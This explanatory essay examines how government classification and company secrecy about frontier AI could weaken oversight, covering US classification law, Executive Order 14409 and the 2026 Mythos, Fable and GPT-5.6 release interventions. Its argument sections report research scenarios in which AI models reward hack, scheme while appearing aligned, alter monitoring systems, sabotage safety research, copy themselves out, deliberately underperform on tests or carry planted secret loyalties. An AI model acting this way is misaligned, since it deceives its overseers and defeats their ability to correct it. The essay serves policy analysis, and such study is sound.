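# National-security secrecy and the oversight of frontier AI

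## What is kept secret about frontier AI, and who is supposed to oversee it?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, including models that their developers have not yet released. A few companies build these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States. The companies keep much of what they know about the models secret, and the US government has begun to keep its own secrets about them. The usual reason for secrecy is that a foreign state or criminal group that learned enough could steal a model, rebuild it or use it for an attack. But auditors, employees, legislators and judges may need the same information to find out whether a model is dangerous or someone is abusing it.

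One of the two dangers at issue is misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims or behaves in ways that its developers did not intend. In a mild example from *The Hidden AI Frontier* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Anthropic's Claude has technically completed assigned tasks while defeating their purpose, which researchers call reward hacking. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, a January 2025 essay by METR, which tests frontier models, describes worse possibilities, in which an AI agent might sabotage research, copy itself out of the company's computers or win over human helpers.

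The other danger is power concentration, in which a small group gains control over AI, and through it over other people, without being subject to ordinary checks. In METR's modest version, a few employees secretly decide how to use an extremely powerful system for their own ideological or practical reasons.

Either problem can begin before the public has heard of the model. Developers first use new models inside the company, sometimes for months, a practice known as internal deployment. When AI Frontiers described the practice in August 2025, OpenAI had a model that it would not release for months, though the model had already performed at gold-medal level on the world's most prestigious mathematics competition. Companies spend part of this period on safety testing. They also have a commercial reason to prolong it, since a model that speeds up research may be worth more as a private tool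 than as a product that rivals can buy.

### What a developer can keep secret

"Secret AI" can refer to quite different things:

- the model weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained model, so that whoever copies them has the model
- training methods, meaning the algorithms, data and engineering techniques that produced it
- capabilities, including the fact that the model exists at all
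- dangerous outputs, such as usable instructions for making a pathogen, which testers may obtain while checking whether the model can supply them
- test results
- incidents, whether thefts, break-ins or cases of a model misbehaving
- the safety case, a structured written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use
- the users who have early access, and what they do with it
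- the rules for release, by which a company or a government decides that a model may go out

The threat to the first two items is real. AI Frontiers reports that a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communications in 2023 and took information about how its researchers design models. In July 2025, a staff member of the Department of Government Efficiency, a US government cost-cutting body, accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of the developer xAI's internal models.

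The items on the list differ greatly in how useful they are to a thief and to an overseer. Stealing the weights gives a thief the whole model. The rules for release are almost useless to a thief, but an overseer can hardly judge a release without them. Test results may help both, because a report that a safeguard fails may also explain how to get around it. METR concedes that transparency sometimes trades off against security, and that hiding a model's existence gives it some protection. It compares the problem to newly found software flaws, which responsible researchers disclose after a delay. On that view, companies should publish how they decide to build, use and release models, but need not publish everything about the models themselves.

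### Four kinds of secrecy

Classification is a formal government decision that only authorised people may see a piece of information, backed by criminal and administrative penalties. The American rules come from *Executive Order 13526* (White House, 2009), which President Barack Obama signed. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), part of the National Archives, supervises the system. The order was still in force in August 2026. ISOO treated it as the source of the rules in *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions*, and its formal notice on the same subject (ISOO, 2026) is dated 17 August.

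Officials may classify information under the order only if four conditions hold. The person deciding must have the authority to classify. The US government must own or control the information, or have produced it or had someone produce it. The information must belong to one of eight categories, which include scientific and technological matters relating to national security and the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems. And the official must be able to identify or describe the damage to national security that disclosure could reasonably cause. Information is classified as Confidential if the expected harm is "damage", Secret if it is "serious damage", and Top Secret if it is "exceptionally grave damage".

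The authority to classify information belongs to the president, the vice president, agency heads and officials whom the president designates, and they can delegate it in writing. Many more people apply classification markings, because anyone who copies or summarises a classified document must carry over its marking and needs no classifying authority to do so. Officials set a declassification date, normally within ten years and at most 25, with exceptions for information such as the identities of intelligence sources and key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction.

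To see classified information, a person needs a security clearance (the government's finding that they are eligible), a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know the specific information. An agency can therefore refuse to show a cleared AI auditor a particular file. Senior officials can restrict access further by creating a special access programme for exceptionally vulnerable information. For the most sensitive of these programmes, an agency head may limit access by the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) to its director.

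The White House order also forbids officials to classify information to conceal violations of law, inefficiency or administrative error, to prevent embarrassment or to restrain competition. They may not classify basic scientific research that has no clear relation to national security, and they must leave information unclassified if they have significant doubt about the need to classify it. The executive branch largely enforces these rules itself. People who lawfully hold a secret can challenge its classification, and outsiders can ask for a declassification review, though it is hard to request a document they don't know exists. Appeals from both go to a panel whose members represent the State, Defense and Justice departments, the National Archives, the Director of National Intelligence and the National Security Advisor.

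The government's own advisers doubt that the limits work well. The Public Interest Declassification Board's *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026) calls overclassification a longstanding problem. Its examples include seventeen of the 9/11 Commission's interview transcripts, which were still classified more than two decades later, against the commission's stated wishes. A September 2026 article from the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech group, *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*, blames administrations of both parties and argues that overclassification leaves lawmakers and the public unable to tell whether the government is acting lawfully.

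AI has no equivalent to the rule that makes certain nuclear information secret by default. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which Congress revised in 1954, created a category called Restricted Data. It covers the design, manufacture and use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material, and the use of that material to produce energy. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) explains that such information is "born secret", meaning it is restricted from the moment someone creates it, without any decision by an official, even if that person is a university physicist working without government money. Officials can later release it if they find no undue risk.

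Export controls are a third kind. They require a licence before anyone sends certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad, and can come close to making a fact secret at home. In the 1990s, the arms export rules required Daniel Bernstein to get a licence for an encryption program he had written as an academic project. He argued in court that he was therefore not free to teach the program, discuss it at conferences or publish it. A federal district court agreed in 1996 that the licensing rules affected speech. Mark and Scher stress that the case set no binding precedent, so it is still unsettled how far the First Amendment's protection of free speech limits controls on software.

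The last kind of secrecy requires no law. A company declines to publish and cites security as the reason, sometimes alongside competition. Outsiders have trouble telling the two motives apart, since withholding information keeps it from both spies and business rivals. The ban on using classification to hide lawbreaking or embarrassment does not apply here, because it binds officials who classify information, and a company that withholds its own information is not classifying it.

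Governments also restrict information through security framing, which means treating a matter as one of national security without formally classifying anything. In 2026 the Pentagon proposed legislation to let the defense secretary exempt "controlled unclassified information" (sensitive material that falls short of classification) from public-access laws, according to CBS News' *Pentagon proposes new secrecy power to withhold unclassified records from public-access laws*.

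### Could the government classify a private company's AI research?

Under the ordinary rules, the government generally could not classify work that a company did with its own money and for its own purposes, because the government would not own, commission or control the result. But research under a government contract can be classified, because the company produces it for the government. So can the results that a federal agency obtains by testing a private model. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, provides for a classified process to assess models' cyber capabilities. A model could therefore remain an ordinary commercial product while the most revealing tests of it were Top Secret.

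Going further and classifying research done without government involvement would take a new law. Mark and Scher find no existing authority for it. Courts now apply the major questions doctrine, which requires an agency to have clear authorisation from Congress before it decides a matter of great economic or political significance. Mark and Scher have no doubt that AI regulation is such a matter, since private investment in AI exceeded $100 billion in 2024. The most likely substitute for a new law is the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct supplies toward national defence. Mark and Scher think it might support compulsory reporting by companies, but Congress wrote it to secure supplies, not to suppress research.

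A new statute would still have to comply with the First Amendment. Mark and Scher consider how it applies to each part of a model separately. Training algorithms are probably protected speech, since engineers write them, read them and argue about them. Weights probably are not protected, because they are instructions to a machine and nobody discusses a model parameter by parameter. Written research has the strongest protection, especially in a university, although courts might give less protection to a company's commercial research.

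Enforcing classification against a private researcher would probably mean a prior restraint, a government ban on speech before it happens. Courts presume that such bans are unconstitutional. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop the *New York Times* from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified Defense Department study. Lawyers read the case as requiring the government to show that publication will surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. The government has met that test once in a case about born-secret information, when a federal judge in 1979 barred *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article that supposedly explained how to build a hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published the material, so no higher court reviewed the ruling.

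Mark and Scher doubt that AI research would pass the test. The judge in 1979 was dealing with a weapon whose effects everyone knew, but as of September 2025 they saw no comparable demonstration of destruction by AI. That could change quickly, and their conclusion would change with it. They think a law requiring government approval before a company releases a model would be more likely to survive a court challenge. Courts could uphold such a law if it had clear standards, prompt decisions and judicial review, and if the government had to justify any refusal.

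This remains a forecast, because no court has ruled on the classification of AI research. It deserves some weight because Mark and Scher support both research classification and approval rules, yet still consider the legal basis for classification uncertain. They also want Congress to exempt the new rules from the usual public comment procedures, which they consider too slow for AI. That exemption would remove one of the opportunities for outsiders to learn what the secrecy rules were.

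The constitutional protection is also limited to cases where a researcher wants to publish and the government wants to stop them. If the company would rather say nothing, there is no speech to protect, and the finding stays inside the company.

### Who is supposed to notice

An oversight channel is any route by which someone able to act on a problem can learn about it. Frontier AI has five main channels.

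- Internal review. A company's safety staff test a new model for dangerous capabilities before their colleagues begin to use it widely, which METR regards as the least a developer should do.
- Outside audit by an external evaluator, an organisation outside the developer that tests its models or inspects its safety practices. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), for instance, tests models for national-security risks before release, by agreement with the companies.
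- Publication. In 2024 researchers showed that a model could pass every safety test and still misbehave when a particular trigger appeared, a result that AI Frontiers cites as a warning about sabotage. Because the researchers published it, every other developer could take it into account.
- An employee's report. An engineer who discovers that managers have left bad test results out of a safety case might tell a regulator, within whatever limits whistleblower law sets.
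- A legislature, a court or the press. A congressional committee, for example, can ask a government contractor for documents. Under an executive order of November 2026, contractors must tell the administration about such requests and withhold whatever it deems privileged, or risk losing their contracts, as Wakeman (2026), in *White House sets limits on contractors' contacts with Congress*, reported.

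## Why would secrecy weaken the detection of misalignment and the checks on power together?

The same oversight channels guard against both dangers. An outside audit can reveal that a model is misaligned or that a few executives have been using it for themselves, so a rule that keeps auditors out hides both problems. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads a forecasting group, made this argument in April 2025 in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. By AGI, or artificial general intelligence, he means AI at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task.

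### The argument, premise by premise

The argument starts from the delay between when a frontier capability first exists and when a company announces it, which Kokotajlo guessed in 2025 was typically three to nine months. He expected company leaders to lengthen this delay as they neared AGI, because they would fear a public backlash, faster competition and a government shutdown. They would also need fewer people than earlier secret technology projects did, because AI would do much of the research, so fewer could leak the secret.

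Only a few dozen people would then be checking whether the AI was aligned. They would work in a sealed-off part of the company and report to an equally small group of executives and officials from the executive branch. Kokotajlo expects this group to face decisions about misalignment, such as whether a well-behaved model is only pretending, or whether to retrain a model so that its reasoning is easier to monitor, even if this would cost money and reduce performance. He also expects decisions about power, such as whether the security team may use the AI to work out which employees are leaking, and whose side the AI should take if the company and the government come into conflict. The same people would settle all of these questions, and hardly anyone else would know that the questions had come up.

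If a company's leaders keep the president uninformed, an employee who reports them might alarm the White House, which could shut the project down. But if the leaders have already told the president that the technology is dangerous and that China must not get it, and have asked for help with security, the president is their partner. Kokotajlo predicts that the president's first thought about a whistleblower will then be "Traitor!", and the White House could help to discredit the employee. It would also hesitate to consult many outside experts because each of them might leak, although the president could hardly judge a safety case without them.

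Kokotajlo thinks the most likely result is a misaligned AI that the small group believes to be aligned. Some alignment failures are harmless enough to find and fix. Others lead the system to stop people from noticing them, and one such failure could be catastrophic once an AI is more capable than its overseers and has wide access to a company's computers. If the AI is aligned, the group instead has unprecedented power. Its members could use the AI to take over the government or, less dramatically, ask it how to avoid trial for the reckless decisions they made along the way.

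The two outcomes overlap in one of the cases he describes, where an AI does exactly what its selfish or careless creators wanted. Because the developers intended the AI's aims, this is better seen as purely a problem of power, though he classes it as misalignment. The model would pass an inspection that checked only whether it followed its developers' wishes.

Some of these premises have more support than others. The delay between developing a model and releasing it is well documented. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it, according to *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. A July 2026 essay, *Model access for third-parties*, predicted that public models would trail the best internal ones by three to six months. In comments on *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*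 on the forum LessWrong, one reader doubted that the delay would hide much, since anyone could guess what a leading company was about to achieve. Another said that people in the industry may well know, but everyone else can dismiss what they hear as hype until a credible source confirms it.

The size of the inner group is a guess, and the premise about the White House comes from reasoning about motives. Events have so far gone partly differently. The executive branch became involved in frontier AI, but through a published order, Executive Order 14409, although the assessments under it are classified. Kokotajlo writes that he is not confident in the argument, though he is more confident in it than in any particular remedy.

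### Why Kokotajlo stopped favouring secrecy

Kokotajlo used to think that openness about AGI would do harm, because public milestones would make rivals race harder and the winner might cut corners on safety or use AGI to seize power. He now believes that rivals will race about as hard as they can whatever a company announces. He also expects the Chinese government to learn about an American project whether or not the American public does, much as Soviet spies knew more about the atomic bomb project than Congress did. If he is right, secrecy keeps overseers ignorant without doing much to hold back the adversary.

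He had also treated openness as if the only options were to publish a model's weights and code or to tell the public almost nothing. He now favours something in between, in which the public knows what the latest models can do and scientists can study them and criticise the safety case, but terrorists cannot get the weights.

The last reason concerns power. Kokotajlo had assumed that the best way to protect against bad people with AGI was for good people to build it first. He came to expect that the situation would be so chaotic that even good people would be tempted by that power. He also came to believe there was a real alternative in which nobody gained that much control.

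Much of this argument depends on the claim about spying. If a company could hide its methods from China, openness would do more harm than Kokotajlo allows. A commenter on *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* pointed out that American companies probably do not spy on one another as well as the Soviet Union spied on the bomb project, so openness could still inform domestic rivals. The change of mind about power does not depend on spying.

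### One hidden deployment, two dangers

The Apollo Research report, published the same month, identifies the same two dangers through different reasoning. Stix and colleagues consider a company that uses its newest model internally to automate AI research. In their scenario for loss of control, the model is scheming, meaning it covertly pursues misaligned goals while pretending to be aligned. Because it does useful work, the developers give it more computing power and more freedom. It alters monitoring systems, sabotages safety research that might expose it, and shapes its successors.

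In the power-concentration scenario, the model may be perfectly obedient. An executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted access to it and gradually come to use it for their own ends. Corporate wrongdoing normally requires the help of other employees and leaves a paper trail, but the AI can do the work those employees would have done.

Outsiders might see no sign of misalignment or a concentration of power. Observers can often tell that a company is making a leap because it is buying chips and building data centres, but AI systems doing research could speed up progress through better software alone. In a rough calculation, Stix and colleagues assume that algorithms improve threefold a year, so that after a year the same performance needs a third of the computing power. If AI systems doing research raised that to ninefold a year, a threefold improvement would take six months,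 because the square root of nine is three. Keeping a model secret for six months would then hide as much progress as keeping it secret for a year did before. The scenarios are hypothetical, and Stix and colleagues acknowledge that very little public information exists about how companies use their models internally.

A second report from April 2025, *AI-Enabled Coups*, explains why an auditor might miss both problems for the same reason. It comes from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, and is mainly about small groups seizing power. One of its concerns is the secret loyalty, a disposition that someone hides in a model so that it serves that person while appearing to serve everybody. An executive could order AI researchers to plant it, and each generation of models could pass it on to the next until the military was using a model that had it.

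A secret loyalty looks to an auditor much like a misaligned goal that arose by accident. In both cases the model conceals an objective and may deliberately do badly on tests to hide its capabilities. Forethought recommends an audit for hidden objectives, with access to the model's internals, its training data, the training code and the record of changes to that code. One would want the same audit for accidental misalignment, but developers guard these things most closely. An auditor who may only ask the model questions is poorly equipped to find a hidden objective of either kind.

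Forethought also thinks security could be a pretext for concentrating power. Heads of state could demand exclusive access to the strongest models, citing national security, and company leaders could ask for unmonitored access to improve their productivity. If a government merged the leading developers into one project, no outsider would understand the latest techniques well enough to check its models, and the project's own audits might rely on AI systems that share any secret loyalty those models have. Forethought grants that a single project could also reduce racing, spend more on safety and protect the weights better. It advises against centralisation unless other risks make it necessary.

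### Common-cause failure

Reliability engineers have long studied single events that defeat several safeguards. The IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, defines common-cause failures as "multiple failures of components from shared root causes". For example, a nuclear power station has several emergency diesel generators so that another can take over if one fails. If the same contaminated fuel gets into all of them, they fail together, however many there are.

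That example comes from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Resolution of Generic Issue 145, Actions to Reduce Common-Cause Failures* (1999), which drew on failures at American reactors between 1980 and 1995. The commission's staff counted 131 common-cause events, some of them partial, and 1,346 independent failures among emergency generators. Human error caused only a small share of common-cause events across all equipment, but it did more damage when it happened, because it often defeated the procedures meant to prevent it. In one case, workers drained the fuel tanks of every emergency generator at once for a chemistry check. A secrecy order is likewise a single human decision that affects safeguards meant to be separate.

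*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) applies the idea to AI safety techniques. If ten techniques each fail 10% of the time and the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion times. If they always fail in the same circumstances, they all fail one time in ten, and nine of them add no protection. The same arithmetic applies to institutions that are meant to back each other up.

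Suppose a company has both a misaligned model and a few executives who are misusing it. Each of the five oversight channels has a 30% chance of catching each problem, independently of the others. The chance that all five miss a given problem is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. If secrecy closes four of them, the chance of a miss rises to 70%. Suppose also that the government imposes such secrecy half the time, either through separate decisions for the two problems or through one decision that covers both.

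| Invented example | A given problem goes uncaught | Both problems go uncaught |
|---|---|---|
| No secrecy, five channels open | 17% | 3% |
| Secrecy, one channel open | 70% | 49% |
| Secrecy half the time, decided separately for each problem | 43% | 19% |
| Secrecy half the time, one decision for both problems | 43% | 26% |

The last figure is the average of 49% and 3%. The 19% is 43% multiplied by itself, because the two misses are independent in that row. Secrecy itself causes most of the damage, raising the chance of missing both problems from 3% to 19% even when the decisions are separate. Making one decision for both adds seven percentage points, though it does not change how often overseers miss each problem.

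Those extra cases matter because catching one problem often leads people to the other. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission found that engineers most often discovered common-cause defects when a routine test revealed a fault in one component and they then inspected its twin. Similarly, an auditor who finds executives misusing a model will probably examine the model more closely too. When nobody catches either problem, no such search begins, and each problem can also make the other worse. For example, Forethought describes a coup whose leaders rely on AI they wrongly believe is loyal and later lose power to it.

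### How classification could sustain itself

The example treats each decision about secrecy as independent of the others. In *Locked Down*, published in August 2026, the AI policy writer Anton Leicht argues that one decision to keep information secret makes the next more likely. Leicht writes that once important information is classified, intelligence agencies can claim that only they have the knowledge, security standards and staff to handle AI policy. Outsiders can't test that claim without a clearance to see the evidence. The agencies therefore get more of the work and learn more that others aren't cleared to know, which strengthens their claim the next time, in what Leicht calls "a self-reinforcing effect".

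This account is easier to believe than Kokotajlo's scenario of executives who recruit the president, because it doesn't require anyone to plot. Leicht expects reluctant officials to respond to one alarming incident after another, adopting restrictions that each seem sensible at the time. In the invented example, if the effect raised the share of cases with secrecy from 50% to 80%, both problems would go uncaught in about 40% of cases.

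The claim is an early forecast, made when the government was planning to classify its decisions about which models count as dangerous. Leicht's own essay contains evidence against the strongest version of it. CAISI, a civilian body, had seemed close to abolition, but officials brought it back in because it was good at testing models. Leicht hopes outside evaluators can gain a role the same way, by becoming better at testing than the National Security Agency. He accepts that the security risks are real and that some tightening of control is coming, and he wants authority spread across several agencies, Congress and outside bodies as that happens.

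### How much oversight would secrecy really remove?

Secrecy may close only some of the channels. Suppose it closes two of the five in the invented example. A given problem then goes uncaught 34% of the time under secrecy, and joint and separate decisions give nearly the same result. Both problems go uncaught in 7.3% of cases if one decision covers them and in 6.5% if the decisions are separate. The common-cause argument is therefore strong only if secrecy is close to complete.

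In mid-2026, a commenter on *Model access for third-parties* noted that METR had publicly confirmed receiving a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol without guardrails for pre-release testing. In the same discussion, a METR employee was unsure how much the organisation could say about its access to models in general. An evaluator who can examine a model but can't talk about it is still useful to the developer, which may fix what the evaluator finds, but is much less useful to a legislator who wants to know whether the developer fixed anything.

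Cleared reviewers might also be better than the people they replace. Outsiders usually work with a public version of a model, while a cleared team could have the weights, the training data and the logs that Forethought wants auditors to see. In the invented example, a single remaining channel would have to catch 83% of problems to match five channels that each catch 30%. That is a high rate, but a well-equipped team with full access might match outsiders who could only send the model questions. Leicht's worry still applies, because the public would have to take the team's catch rate on trust.

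The five open channels are not really independent either. If auditors, journalists and legislators all rely on the developer's own safety report, they are closer to one channel than to five, and secrecy removes less than the example suggests. Sharing tools also makes reviewers less independent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment in which five AI coding agents, using 23 models between them, wrote 48 versions of the same program, and the versions often failed in the same way. Outside reviewers who all use similar AI models to inspect a new model may share its blind spots. A cleared team may share them too, and would have fewer people from different backgrounds to notice them.

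Reviewers with security clearances can replace open scrutiny better for detecting misalignment than for checking abuse of power. A company's leaders usually want to know if their model is misaligned, because it could harm them too, so they support a skilled internal team that looks for it. If the leaders are abusing the model themselves, they have no such reason to want anyone to find out. A review for that kind of abuse has to be independent of them, and giving clearances to more of their own staff does not make it independent.

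*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that disclosure restores oversight when the obstacle is a company's secrecy, but not when a system is too capable for its overseers to evaluate. Outsiders would then need strong AI to help them, and secrecy keeps them from using the strongest systems. *Model access for third-parties* uses a forecast in which AI makes insiders 84 times faster at software research in February 2029, but makes people using models three months older only nine times faster. The essay warns that these figures probably exaggerate the gap, because outsiders do other kinds of work where AI helps less. Still, if progress accelerates, even a constant delay in access puts overseers further behind.

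### Would openness disperse power?

One commenter on *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* shares Kokotajlo's fear but rejects his remedy. The commenter argues that whoever chooses a superintelligent AI's goals will hold all the power. If the developers choose in secret, they hold it. If they tell the president, the president can take control of the project by force or by manipulating the democratic process. If they go public and try to consult everyone, the government may still step in, and nobody has a reliable way to combine everyone's wishes into one set of instructions. Another commenter hoped that a well-meaning company would hide the last stage from the White House, so that secrecy would check the government's power.

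Kokotajlo concedes much of this. He writes that even with his proposals for publicity, the same tiny group would make the decisions, though more people would join the debate beforehand. Openness therefore helps detect misalignment more than it helps control power. Developers have every reason to act if outsiders show that a model is deceiving them, but if outsiders show that the developers are gathering power, someone else must be able to stop them.

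Even so, secrecy makes a seizure of power harder to stop. Courts, legislators and rival companies can resist one only if they learn of it while they still have some power themselves. The objection assumes that one AI suddenly becomes so powerful that whoever controls it controls everything. If power builds up over months or years, people who know about it have time to resist.

### Secrecy without a government

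Companies may do the same harm on their own. A model is valuable as a private research tool, and Stix and colleagues point out that a company that expects the winner to take the whole market also doesn't want to show rivals what it has. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) contrasts publicly released models, whose visible problems often push companies to make improvements, with internal models, which get no outside scrutiny. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that even insurers, investors and policymakers know little about how developers build, test and safeguard their systems.

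This weakens the case against national-security secrecy in particular, because overseers don't start with five working channels. If commercial secrecy has already reduced the five channels in the invented example to two, overseers miss a given problem 49% of the time. Government secrecy that closes one more raises this to 70%. That increase is serious, but much smaller than a rise to 70% from 17%, the rate with all five channels open. Declassification alone would also achieve little, since a company could withhold the same facts as trade secrets.

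A company that hides a model on its own still risks the government finding out and intervening. When the government shares the secret, it has its own reasons to keep it, and an employee who reveals classified information risks prison as well as dismissal. Of Kokotajlo's premises, the one about the White House therefore most distinguishes a national-security secret from an ordinary business secret, though it is also among the least certain.

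## What has the US government kept secret about frontier AI in 2026?

Since June 2026 the US government has been building a system to review frontier models before their release. The order that set it up is public, but the test is classified and the rules for taking part are unpublished.

The system grew out of Anthropic's own decision in April to announce Mythos Preview but keep it from the public because of the model's hacking abilities. The White House was still negotiating for access when Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) reported that only some agencies could use the model. They included CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and helps to protect military networks. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to defend civilian networks, had no access.

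President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. According to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), an earlier draft gave the government 90 days to examine a model. Trump rejected that draft over concerns that it would stifle innovation, and the final order allows 30 days.

### What section 3 of the order provides

Section 3 of the order, as the White House published it, gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to create a classified process for measuring models' "advanced cyber capabilities", including a threshold above which a model counts as a covered frontier model. The NSA's director decides which models cross it, after consulting other officials. Agencies share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a developer has no right to learn how its own model scored. Hickok (2026) points out in *Transparency and Accountability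 Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* that the people who built a model may lack the clearance to see its assessment.

The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. Under it, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to "other trusted partners", and can help choose those partners. The section states that it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Under a later clause, the order gives nobody a right they could enforce in court.

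Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* argues that the 30 days come before the trusted partners receive the model, though press reports often described them as a review before public release. The order sets no limit on how long the partners may then have the model to themselves, so the government and a developer could decide never to release it more widely. The order doesn't define a trusted partner.

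### Two interventions before the rules existed

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to two models, Mythos 5 and its toned-down consumer version, Fable 5. The ban applied inside the United States too, and it included Anthropic's own foreign employees, as Froman notes in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*. In response, Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone. Even parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 for a time, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*.

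The department did this by secret letter. Export rules let it send one company a confidential "is informed" notice saying that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The text became public because Bloomberg printed it four days later. The reason, according to the Brennan Center, was that another company had apparently warned officials that foreign adversaries might get around the models' restrictions on finding software flaws.

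The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that the legal basis was weak. The department relied partly on a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia and China, but it barred foreigners of every nationality. It also had to treat using a chatbot as an export. Sharing technology with a foreigner in the United States can count as an export, but only if it "releases" the technology, and a chatbot user never sees the model's weights or code.

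The department would probably reply that foreign developers can send a model huge numbers of questions and train their own model on the answers (known as distillation). The Harvard Law Review doubts that this would succeed. Compiled software can also be reverse-engineered with effort, yet the rules expressly say that showing it to a foreigner in the United States is not an export. A company challenged the directive in court on 23 June, and the administration lifted the restrictions on 1 July (Conner 2026, *The Many Open Questions*, Lawfare).

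On 26 June, OpenAI launched its GPT-5.6 models to only a small group of partners. It said the government had asked for this and knew who the partners were. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the change "bad news", since the company had planned to open the models to everyone that day. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes both statements. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reported that OpenAI also said such a process should not become the long-term default.

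It is unclear who chose those partners. OpenAI said only that it had shared their participation with the government, whereas RANE describes them as vetted by the government. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch, and the models became public the next day. By then, the partners had had exclusive access for 13 days.

Neither intervention could have followed the procedure in the order. The classified test was not ready on 12 June, and the order gave the Commerce Department only a consulting role in designing it. Coleman (2026) notes in *Coleman's AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)* that GPT-5.6 reached the public weeks before officials finished the framework. So the best-documented cases of government control over a release provide little evidence of how the rules work, because officials were acting without them.

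### A framework that a few companies have read

By late July Google, Anthropic and OpenAI were reviewing a draft of the framework. The final text seems to be short. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that the government's list of records withheld in a freedom-of-information lawsuit includes a seven-page "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" dated 31 July. Officials briefed leading developers on 4 August. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the White House did not plan to publish the text and that companies without an invitation remained uninformed.

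Most of what the public knows about the framework's contents comes from people who spoke anonymously to reporters. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026), a *Wall Street Journal* report, says the framework asks the makers of closed US models, whose weights outsiders cannot download, to submit models with state-of-the-art abilities in cybersecurity and hacking. The sources expected it to affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but possibly not Meta or Elon Musk's SpaceX.

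The framework exempts open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, once their developers have released them, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). The exemption covers the leading Chinese open models, whose developers would be unlikely to volunteer for an American review anyway. It may not last. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials had told the industry they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models.

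At the briefing, officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models that were as close as possible to public release. This may matter more for oversight than the exemption, because the government may not learn about a model until the company has used it internally for months. By then, the model could already have sabotaged research inside the company, or a few executives could have used it for their own purposes.

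On 27 August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference that the agency wanted access to "all the models" and that many conversations with frontier companies were under way. He did not name the companies or say whether any had supplied an unreleased model, and Defense One could not tell whether the programme was fully running. CBS News found the framework still unpublished two weeks later, as did Conner in mid-October.

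### The models that officials reportedly rejected in private

The most serious claim about the system is among the least documented. On 6 December, VandeHei (2026) wrote in the Axios article *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the administration "has rejected or pulled back several models". VandeHei had spent the week in Washington and San Francisco, and the article is mainly about AI companies' private warnings to the government over encryption. The sentence about rejected models cites no source, not even an anonymous official, and gives no model, company, date or reason.

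"Several" may refer only to Mythos 5, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, three releases that the government is known to have withdrawn or delayed. But the sentence comes straight after a statement that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows their release, which suggests there were other cases. If there were, and the companies had no real choice, officials have been using the kind of power that the order disclaims.

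The government could have done what VandeHei describes without leaving a public trace. The letter of 12 June came to light quickly because products that people were using disappeared. A similar letter about an unreleased model would not take away anything the public was using, and a company that quietly agreed to hold a model back would just seem slow to launch it. However, the claim currently rests on one sentence in one article, and it needs confirmation from a named official, a company or a document.

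VandeHei also writes that the NSA is the only federal agency with the skill and staff to probe the best models for weaknesses. Leicht had predicted that intelligence agencies would make this claim. CAISI's success at testing models is evidence against the claim.

### What is public, what is reported and what is unknown

| | On the public record | From reporting without named sources | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
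| Threshold | The NSA's director applies a classified cyber test | State-of-the-art hacking ability in a closed US model | The score, and whether it is fixed or moves with the best models |
| Participants | The NSA is talking to frontier developers | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the likeliest | Who has agreed to take part or submitted a model |
| Trusted partners | Developers and the government choose them together | Companies could not tell who would qualify | The criteria, the length of their early access and whether foreign governments are eligible |
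| Appeals | The order creates no enforceable rights | Nothing | What a developer can do if it disputes a decision |
| Misalignment | The order asks for tests of cyber capability only | The framework's test also concerns hacking | Whether testers look for anything else |
| Blocked models | Export limits on Mythos 5 and Fable 5; a request to limit GPT-5.6 | Officials rejected or pulled back several models | Which models, when and why |

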